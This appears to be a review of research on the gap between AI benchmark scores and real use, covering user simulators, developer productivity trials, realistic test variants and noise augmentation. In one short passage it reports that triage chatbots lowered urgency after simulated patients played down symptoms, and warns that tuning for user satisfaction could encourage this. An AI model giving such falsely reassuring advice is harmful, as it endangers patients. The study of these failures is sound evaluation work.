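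Medical training alone does not ensure that people perform better with a model. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports a small pilot trial in which teams of students could consult a model however they liked during simulated emergencies. These teams were neither faster nor more accurate than teams without the model, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team with the model chose a wrong answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, whose median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with a model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

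These comparisons make it plausible that the prepared prompt and the complete case helped the students succeed. None of the trials varied only the completeness of the input, so the size of its effect is unknown. For a hospital, the German result applies to a product that receives the whole patient record, while the British result is the better guide to a chat window open to the public.

### Replacing simulated customers with people

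Developers of agents face the same cost problem as medical researchers, and usually solve it with user simulators. The AWS comparison behind the "37% gap" relied on one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how replacing real users with simulators affects the results.

Zhou and colleagues used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a shop. In each task, a simulator receives a customer's goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and exchanges messages with an agent that can look up and change records. An automatic check then compares the final database with the expected one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The researchers kept the tasks, the check and the agent, GPT-5.2, but replaced the simulator with 451 people who played the customers. Three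 separate groups of people covered all the tasks. The researchers then compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour: style, the amount of information in each message, clarification, and reactions to errors. For each behaviour, the researchers compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

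similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent in a survey afterwards.

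| Component | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information in each message | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The human index is 92.7 rather than 100 because groups of people also differ from one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. The index gives politeness as much weight as the agent's success rate. For a tester who only wants an accurate pass rate, the fifth score matters most, and DeepSeek-V3.1 came much closer to the human level on that score than on the overall index, where it scored 76.0.

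The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations. Zhou and colleagues call the simulators an "easy mode" for several reasons. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, whereas a simulator tends to supply the full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent does not have to ask. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o was more likely to try another approach politely, which it did in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% of people's.

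These differences would all make an agent's work easier, but the study did not test how much each contributes to the higher success rate. It also measured behaviour by matching words and patterns, which can misclassify a message.

A simulator that lowers the agent's success rate is not necessarily more realistic. When four models trained specifically to imitate people or users played the user, the agent succeeded less often than it did with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role instructions. One of the four sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

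Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not work in a small trial. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the match in success rates got worse. More capable models were not reliably better simulators either, so a tester cannot assume that a newer model solves the problem.

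Zhou and colleagues recommend using user simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field. If the agents rank in the same order with people as with the simulator, the simulator was good enough for ranking them. Their participants were mostly English speakers in the United States playing a role, so a company with other customers would need its own comparison.

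Researchers can also use simulators to test specific user behaviour that causes trouble. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients who played down their symptoms, with remarks such as "literally just a tiny amount" about bleeding. Triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in children, but tended to lower the urgency after such remarks. Like other targeted tests, this one does not measure how often the chatbots would fail with real patients.

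### What an automatic reward and a user's rating each miss

The study with τ-bench also compared the automatic reward with how the people who held the conversations judged them. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore about as likely to call a conversation successful when it failed the automatic check as when it passed. They also rated efficiency and how human the agent seemed nearly the same in both groups.

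The check covers only whether the database ends up in one expected state. It can reject a different solution that suits the customer, and it does not measure whether the agent asked tedious questions. It also gives no separate credit for correctly refusing a request that company policy forbids. Some disagreements come from faults that later audits found in this version of τ-bench.

A participant's opinion can also be wrong. Someone playing a customer may be satisfied with an agent that changed the wrong booking, a mistake a real customer would discover at the airport. A company needs both the reward and the participant's rating because they measure different things.

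A language model did not substitute well for the customer's opinion. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on whether it had completed the task.

Users' ratings are a particularly poor measure of safety. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), ten laypeople gave similar ratings to medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The sample is tiny, but *SIM-UT* points to a related danger. A patient who has just played down a symptom will probably welcome a reassuring reply, so a chatbot tuned for user satisfaction may learn to give dangerous advice.

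### Whether AI tools made programmers faster

For a tool that helps with paid work, time is a more direct measure of usefulness than a rating. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. After a programmer had described a task and estimated its length, a random draw decided whether AI tools were allowed. When they were, programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

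The outcome was the relative change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting AI to shorten the work by 39% and machine-learning researchers expecting 38%.

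The estimated slowdown depends partly on the analysis. A plain ratio of the average times gives 34%, because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that. The programmers reported their own times, though most also recorded their screens. Other ways of measuring and analysing gave similar results, but the interval is wide enough that the true slowdown could have been very small.

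Screen recordings and interviews suggest where the time went. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time, and waiting for the AI took another 4%. They knew their projects well, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. The projects also averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, which code that passes its tests often fails to meet when maintainers review it. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time.

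The slowdown finding applies to early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original programmers (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). A small slowdown is therefore still possible for both groups.

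METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks and people for which AI probably saved the most time. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have deterred others. Some programmers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their times hard to interpret. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

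An independent analysis of the same data gives some support to this explanation. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the programmers held back many more tasks of that kind, the overall figure is too low.

Figures from ordinary work avoid this selection but have no control group. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that the code is no wordier than before and that each line is worth as much, and others at METR disagree with it. Becker and colleagues had measured time on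 tasks defined in advance because AI can increase the amount of code without increasing the work done.

Time is an incomplete measure too, since people with AI may take on different work. With AI, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive data display that might otherwise have taken days. The researcher would probably never have built it without AI, so the time saved overstates the gain. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much faster they were. Their answers are still self-reports, and the programmers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

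For later trials, METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer to work either always or never with AI. The last option stops programmers from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but it makes those who rely on AI even less likely to enrol. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by running its comparison before the tool is available to everyone, while staff are still willing to work without it.

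## Building test variants that resemble real inputs

Trials with people are slow and must be repeated for each new system. A faster approach is to rewrite a benchmark's inputs to resemble what real users send, while keeping its tasks and scoring rule. These naturalistic test variants also keep the original items' answers, so testers don't have to work out the right answer to each one, as they would with messages collected from users.

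CheckList's invariance tests also change inputs, but testers choose those changes to find faults. Naturalistic variants should show how well a system will do in deployment, so their changes must match what users do and how often they do it.

### From real inputs to a paired score

1. Sample real inputs from the people who will use the system, and remove anything they did not write themselves.
2. Describe how these inputs differ from the benchmark's. This means choosing a few properties, such as length, tone, spelling and the kinds of information included, and labelling both sets by the same rules.
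3. Rewrite the benchmark items to match. Versions that change only one property help to explain any drop in the score.
4. Check that the right answer is unchanged. People should compare a sample of variants with the originals, and other people should try to answer the variants.
5. Weight each kind of variant by how often it occurs among the real inputs.
6. Run the same systems on both versions of every item and report the difference.

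The weighted score is w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …, where each w is the share of real inputs of one kind and each A is the system's accuracy on variants of that kind. If 70% of real requests are brief and 30% are detailed, a system that correctly handles 45% of brief variants and 55% of detailed variants has a weighted score of 48%.

Pairing each variant with its original makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a system solves 220 of 400 original items and 195 of their variants, a drop of 6.25 percentage points. It solves 60 items only in the original version (b) and 35 only in the variant (c). With n = 400 pairs, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 2.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 4.7 points. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of items would give a margin of 6.9 points, which is too wide to rule out zero change.

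### How people ask coding agents for help

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure for coding agents in *RealSWE*. They took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. They kept the requests that asked for new code or for debugging, which left 1,589, and then discarded more than half of these. A language model had written 542 of them, mostly plans generated by Claude Code, and other software had inserted text into 273. Only 718 were clearly written by people.

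The researchers compared these with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.4 labelled the kinds of information in each. Nearly all contained a statement of the problem, but they differed greatly in what else they included:

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark items |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault (bug fixes) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
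| Software environment (bug fixes) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (new features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

Most real requests (88%) contained only a problem statement, sometimes with miscellaneous details such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of benchmark items. Real requests were also mostly casual in tone (87%), while 94% of benchmark items were formal.

GPT-5.4 divided each benchmark description into these kinds of information without changing the words, so that the researchers could leave out any of them. It then rewrote the text in a casual style but kept code, error messages and file paths. A task was usable only if it had every kind of information. After the researchers added missing environment details to 101 tasks, 403 qualified, and a quality check removed 22. The remaining 381 "task families" consist of 192 bug fixes and 189 new features, each with several versions of the same request.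 One short version is "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

Two people checked the quality of 100 examples from each stage. GPT-5.6 Terra then evaluated every candidate. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 97% of the decisions about dividing the text and 99% of those about rewriting it.

In the final benchmark, 73% of tasks have only a problem statement and 27% add miscellaneous details, close to the proportions among the short real requests. Seven models attempted both versions of each task three times, and these are their average success rates:

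| Model | Original | Realistic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

(Kim and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding.) The average drop was 6.4 points, with 9.1 on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features.

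MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task. Kim and colleagues conclude that realistic inputs can change rankings, but the evidence is thin. They report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between the two models, counting a task as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeeded. The shift is only 1.5 points when calculated from the average success rates in the table. The seven models also form 21 pairs, so one significant result could easily be chance.

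### Which missing information mattered

An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also rewrote tasks to resemble what real users write. According to Kim and colleagues, it changed several properties at once, so it could not show which of them lowered the scores. They varied each property separately on four of the seven models.

They tested the effect of style by rewriting the complete description casually without removing any information. The average score did not change on bug fixes. It fell 1.8 points on new features, and none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant.

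They then removed information from the bug reports step by step. Removing the miscellaneous details, the environment and the steps to reproduce the fault lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points on average, with a significant drop for all four models. The order of removal might have mattered, so the researchers also added the desired behaviour to five different combinations of other information for the two DeepSeek models. This raised scores every time, by 6.4 to 10.4 points.

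For new features, stating the motivation raised scores by 3.4 points on average, but the effect was significant for only one model. A feature request already describes what the software should do, which may be why the motivation helped less.

The other details had a small effect, but the margins of error were several points wide, so modest benefits are possible. Every version kept the error messages, which counted as part of the problem statement, so the results are no reason for developers to leave them out.

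### Why the 6.4 points are uncertain

The hidden tests did not change when the request became shorter. If a request no longer specifies the desired behaviour, several fixes may be reasonable, but the tests may accept only one. SWE-bench Pro makes this more likely, because its descriptions come with a list of requirements that the tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the description before dividing it up, so removing the desired behaviour probably also removed some of the requirements. OpenAI's audits had already found tests in both benchmarks that check for things missing from the description, and shortening a description creates more such cases. Some of the agents' failed fixes might therefore have satisfied a user. But users who leave out the desired behaviour usually have one in mind, so the tests probably don't account for the whole drop.

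The choice of tasks may also have enlarged the drop. Every task had to contain all the kinds of information, whereas the average benchmark item has 2.9 of them, so more could be removed from these tasks than from most. The final benchmark also leaves out the 12% of real requests that gave more information. On the other hand, bug fixes make up half of its tasks but 59% of the real requests, and reweighting the two averages to match the real share would raise the drop from 6.4 to about 6.9 points.

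GPT-5.4 did the rewriting, so the result for style applies to its version of casual writing. Real developers' requests may be harder to understand, with typos, unfinished sentences and references to things on their screen. Developers may also write short requests mainly for small tasks, while the variants pair short requests with large tasks.

The sample contains only first messages, and the agents could not ask what the user wanted. A multi-turn test would be needed to measure how much of the loss agents could recover by asking. Kim and colleagues also did not test the strongest models then available, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and stronger ones have appeared since.

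### Artificial errors compared with natural ones

Spelling mistakes are easier to simulate than missing information because a program can insert them into any benchmark, but it is hard to know whether people make such mistakes. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 1,190 SQuAD questions by producing each kind of error both artificially and naturally.

A program made artificial typing errors by changing a letter in a quarter of the words to a neighbouring one on the keyboard. Three people made natural ones by retyping the questions without seeing what they typed. For speech, a recogniser transcribed either a synthetic voice or recordings of people. Machine translation from English to German and back produced the artificial translation errors. For the natural ones, professional translators put the questions into German, and Google's system translated them back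 into English.

These are the average losses across the four question-answering systems:

| Source of errors | Artificial (F1 points lost) | Natural (F1 points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Speech recognition | 5.3 | 13.9 |
| Translation from German | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The artificial typing test exaggerated the problem more than fourfold, mainly because people misspelled only about 9% of words. The synthetic voice understated the problem, since the recogniser's word error rate was 17% on it and 31% on real voices. Some of the drop in performance came from missing punctuation, which wouldn't be counted as a recognition error. Speech recognisers usually leave punctuation out, and removing it from the original questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points.

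German was also an easy case for translation. BERT scored 84.7 on the English questions and 80.0 on those translated from German, but only 71.0 on those from Thai.

The systems ranked in much the same order whether the errors were artificial or natural, so Ravichander and colleagues consider artificial errors useful for choosing a system. But artificial errors are a poor guide to how much the system's score will drop. The natural errors came from a handful of people rather than a sample of users. People who can see their own typing would also presumably correct some of their mistakes. The four systems are now obsolete, but the comparison is still a useful check on any program that generates errors.

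### More realistic typing errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates typing errors more closely, in 12 languages. It leaves numbers unchanged, picks longer words more often, and puts more errors in the middle and at the end of a word. It replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, inserts or deletes a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters that a typist would type with different hands.

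On average, people judged 10.0 out of 15 English sentences with MulTypo's errors to be natural, compared with 4.8 for a program that made the same edits without regard to the keyboard. MulTypo's errors also seemed more natural in most of the other languages, usually by a smaller margin, but in Arabic they seemed no more natural than the simpler program's.

The researchers tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. With typing errors in 10% of words, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model lost 3.7% of its average score, and the smallest lost 9.9%. The losses also varied considerably by task. Qwen models' scores on natural language inference hardly fell with errors in 10% of words, but with errors in 70% of words, their accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MGSM fell from about 40% to 27%.

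The type of error mattered as much as the rate. These are the MGSM scores of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters:

| Share of words with errors | Random edits | Errors from Wikipedia's edit history | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic errors because they have seen similar ones in training. MulTypo's rule about numbers may also help, since changing a figure in a mathematics problem changes the answer. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so they are not purely typing errors.

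In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, people who couldn't see what they were typing misspelled about 9% of words, so the 10% rate is the most plausible of the three. The higher rates are stress tests that can show which model fails first, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a company's users will experience. MulTypo also covers only physical keyboards, while phones produce different errors and correct some automatically.

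Keyboard errors also depend on the language. Researchers have built a separate benchmark of writing errors in French. People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so a single typing error can turn a whole word into nonsense, as when someone types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation).

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) simulated typing and conversion errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models. Average accuracy was 60.9% on the original questions. It fell by 4.7 points when two letters were swapped before conversion to Japanese script and by 6.7 points when one letter was wrong. Choosing the wrong word with the same pronunciation lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Leaving the Japanese input mode on while typing English words, or using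 wide versions of letters and digits, had practically no effect. The errors that lowered accuracy most in this test may be the ones users are least likely to send, because users would probably notice the nonsense these errors produce and retype it, while a wrong word with the right pronunciation is easier to miss.

### Dialects of English

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used grammatical rules to rewrite questions from three benchmarks in six varieties of English, leaving the answers unchanged. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" can become "She always be studying".

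Most of the drops in accuracy were small. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4o-mini was right 87.7% of the time in standard American English, 85.8% in African American English and 84.6% in Singaporean English. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell further, from 85.4% in standard American English to 79.8% in Singaporean English. On the science questions in SciQ, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy never fell by more than 1.6 points.

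The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, a reduction of up to 20%, which seems to come from analyzing only the questions a model had answered correctly in standard English. By that measure, Gemma-2B lost 21.6 points on MMLU in Singaporean English. But its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both versions, so about as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Guessing would give 25%, and many of Gemma's answers were probably guesses that any change in wording could alter. An analysis of only the initially correct answers can find losses but not gains, so a paired comparison has to count both.

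Another problem is that the overall scores come from different sets of questions. For each variety, Pan and colleagues scored only the questions that the rules had changed, but they compared the result with accuracy on nearly all the standard questions. GPT-4o-mini appears to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, more than in any other variety, although the Chicano English rules changed the fewest questions. Its score in Chicano English covers 6,772 questions and its standard score covers 11,672, so the smaller set may have been harder.

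In the American dialects, three grammatical features each accounted for 64 to 85% of the total loss on the questions where that feature could apply: using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a shop on the corner"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "y'all". These figures again count only questions that a model had first answered correctly.

The rewriting software applies rare features more often than speakers use them, which could exaggerate the drop. But Pan and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which models did worse on African American English written by people than on text from the same software, so the artificial version may understate the problem, as with speech. Testing on real messages from speakers of each dialect would resolve this better than writing more elaborate rules.

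### Rewrites that damage the question

A rewrite can also make a question unanswerable, which lowers the score however good the system is. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They rewrote six benchmarks with rules that imitate how native speakers of eight other languages might write English, added typing errors from MulTypo, and tested four models on each change separately and on both together.

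GPT-5.2 solved 96.8% of the original GSM8K problems. Typing errors alone lowered its accuracy to 95.5% at the 10% rate and 91.0% at the 70% rate. The second-language styles lowered it more, to 87.4% for the French style and 71.7% for the Arabic style.

Liu and colleagues then asked people whether the rewritten prompts kept the original meaning and all the information needed for the task. For the second-language styles, only 60 to 73% did. For typing errors, 88% did at the 10% error rate, 77% at 40% and 63% at 70%. GPT-5.2's average accuracy across the eight styles was 77.2%, 19.6 points below its accuracy on the original prompts. Since more than a quarter of the rewrites had changed the meaning or left out needed information, these flaws could account for the entire drop.

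That estimate of the damage is uncertain. The check on second-language styles covered 45 source prompts, ten of them from GSM8K. A check on prompts that combined these styles with typing errors used only 12, and people judged 92% of these intact at the lowest error rate, a higher share than in the first check. Adding errors cannot repair a prompt, so either the samples or the raters' standards must have differed. Liu and colleagues also warn that the styles are experimental rules that do not represent real groups of writers. The results therefore do not show that Arabic speakers get worse answers than French speakers.

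The study's other question was whether the two losses add up. The researchers calculated

δ = (loss from style + loss from typing errors) − loss from both together

With the Arabic style and the highest rate of typing errors combined, GPT-5.2 lost 32.2 points, which is 1.3 more than the sum of the two separate losses (25.1 and 5.8). On GSM8K, the two losses added up almost exactly on average. On MT-Bench, where a language model rates conversations from 0 to 5, the combined loss was larger than the sum for DeepSeek-V3.2 and smaller for Qwen2.5-7B. Testers whose users have both kinds of difficulty should therefore test them together.

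Reference answers can also be wrong when a rewriting method produces new problems. *RePro* (2026) examined several methods for rewriting mathematics problems. With two of them, about 90% of the reference answers were correct at the easiest levels but only 75 to 80% at the hardest. If a fifth of the reference answers are wrong, a system that solves every problem scores about 80%. Such errors lower the scores of the best systems most, because those systems would otherwise have got the affected items right.

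A test item can still be valid after its meaning changes. Translation through Hindi reversed one of Ravichander and colleagues' questions, turning "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" into a question about which market had replaced it. Somebody who asked in Hindi would still want the original answer, so it is fair to count the failure against a product that includes the translator. If a program made the same change while imitating a dialect, the item would be invalid, because a speaker of that dialect would not have reversed the question.

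### Legal questions from people without a lawyer

A benchmark can leave out the people its developers hope to help, as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues about law. Many researchers say language models will help people who cannot afford a lawyer. But in every legal benchmark Lou and Shin know of, an expert has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. They consider this preparation a large part of a lawyer's work, so the benchmarks measure how well a model does after a lawyer has helped.

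Two studies provide direct evidence that people without lawyers write differently from lawyers. In a survey of US federal courts, chief judges and clerks described filings that omitted important information or buried it in a long narrative. In a controlled experiment, laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the laypeople's lower overall. About three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer.

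Lou and Shin conclude that language models will do worse for people without lawyers, but they did not test any model on such people's writing. They infer this from other researchers' findings that models do worse when a prompt leaves out information or puts the important part in the middle of a long text. They also suggest that progress on current benchmarks could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, but they have no measurements over time to support this prediction.

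In their own small experiment, they gave GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law exams. In one version they put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word, producing instructions such as "lease select ll statements taht do nt apply". In others they surrounded the question with descriptions of scenery or scattered these between its sentences. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking sometimes changed.

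With 100 questions, accuracy has a margin of error of up to ten points. Even the lowest rate of typing errors is well above what people produced in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment. The questions still contained every relevant fact in legal language, so the experiment did not test the omissions and lay wording central to the argument. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a demonstration and do not draw firm conclusions from it.

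The UK medical trial makes their inference more plausible, because about half of the opening messages the researchers examined left out information the model needed. A legal version of the RealSWE procedure could measure the effect. Researchers would collect questions from people without lawyers, record which facts they leave out or misunderstand, and rewrite cases with known outcomes to include the same omissions and misunderstandings. Lawyers would then have to decide whether each rewritten case still has one right answer. If a decisive fact is missing, the right response may be to ask for it, and the scoring rule would have to credit that.

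## Training on noisy and reworded text

When typing errors or unusual wording lower a system's score, one remedy is to train the system on text with the same features. Developers seldom have enough labelled text of this kind, so they use data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing examples to the training data. Most methods keep each example's label, on the assumption that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. Counterfactually augmented data is an exception, because its examples are edited to change the answer.

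### Six ways to alter one sentence

A company training a classifier to recognise complaints might include the example "The delivery came late and the box was empty."

| Method | What a program does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces a word with a synonym | The delivery came late and the carton was empty. |
| Random insertion | Adds a synonym of one of the words at a random place | The delivery came late and the vacant box was empty. |
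| Random swap | Exchanges two words | The box came late and the delivery was empty. |
| Random deletion | Removes a word | The delivery came and the box was empty. |
| Back-translation | Translates the sentence into another language and back | The shipment arrived too late, and the carton was empty. |
| Typing-error injection | Adds, removes, replaces or swaps letters | The delivrey came late and the box was emoty. |

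The first four operations make up Easy Data Augmentation, which Wei and Zou proposed in *EDA* (2019). They need little more than a list of synonyms. Back-translation needs two translation systems, but it can change the structure of a sentence as well as its words.

All six results are still complaints. But if the classifier had to detect late deliveries, the deletion would have made the label wrong, and the classifier would be trained on a mislabeled example. The program cannot detect this error. It can also pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, such as "rear" for "back" in "to back the government".

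### Why noise might help, and why pretraining may already do the job

One possible benefit of training on noisy or reworded text is wider coverage. A classifier that has only seen "box" in complaints may learn nothing about "carton", and synonym replacement supplies the missing word. The other is regularisation, or discouraging a model from fitting accidental details of its training examples. If the errors differ each time a sentence comes up, the model cannot rely on exact spellings. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) connects this to Bishop's 1995 result that adding a little random noise to numerical inputs has the same effect as penalising a model whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly. The result is only an analogy for text, because words cannot be changed by small numerical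 amounts.

Modern language models may not need either benefit. Their pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text, already included "carton" and "shipment". It probably also included many common misspellings, as Zhao and colleagues suggested.

In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested whether augmentation still helps pretrained models. They applied Easy Data Augmentation and back-translation to BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on six datasets, with tasks including judging film reviews, sorting questions by type and natural language inference. For back-translation, they translated each sentence into German, produced six English versions and kept the one that differed most from the original.

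They also varied the number of training examples, since augmentation ought to help most when data is scarce. For comparison, they quoted Wei and Zou's results for two older designs without pretraining, an LSTM and a CNN. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | 500 training examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| CNN, no pretraining | +2.1 | +0.5 |
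| BERT | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| XLNet | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The figures for the pretrained models overstate the benefit of augmentation because they use the better result from the two augmentation methods. This gave augmentation twice as many attempts at finding good settings as ordinary training. Much of BERT's gain also came from one dataset, MultiNLI. For RoBERTa, training without augmentation was significantly better in 28% of the comparisons.

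Longpre and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining explains the pattern, since BERT had the least and gained the most. They also examined film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred such reviews contained 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the dataset, compared with an average of 116 for random samples. This fits the idea that pretraining and augmentation both help with rare words, but the evidence is indirect because the three models also differ in other ways.

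The full training sets had fewer than 9,000 examples, and the test sentences came from the same datasets as the training sentences. The study therefore shows that these methods did little for ordinary benchmark scores. It didn't test whether they help with the misspelled or oddly worded inputs that a deployed system receives.

### Noisy instructions for large language models

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested noisy inputs on four models that had only been pretrained: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 122,806 instructions with example responses, altering 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions in separate runs.

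Each altered instruction had one of six kinds of noise. The program removed all common function words, such as "the" and "of", or it shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled about a quarter of the words. It left the rest of the example unchanged, including any text the instruction referred to. The researchers added the same six kinds of noise to the benchmarks' instructions.

These scores come from tests in which every instruction had noise. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and here the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

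| Model | MMLU: untuned | MMLU: clean tuning | MMLU: noisy tuning | BIG-Bench Hard: untuned | BIG-Bench Hard: clean tuning | BIG-Bench Hard: noisy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
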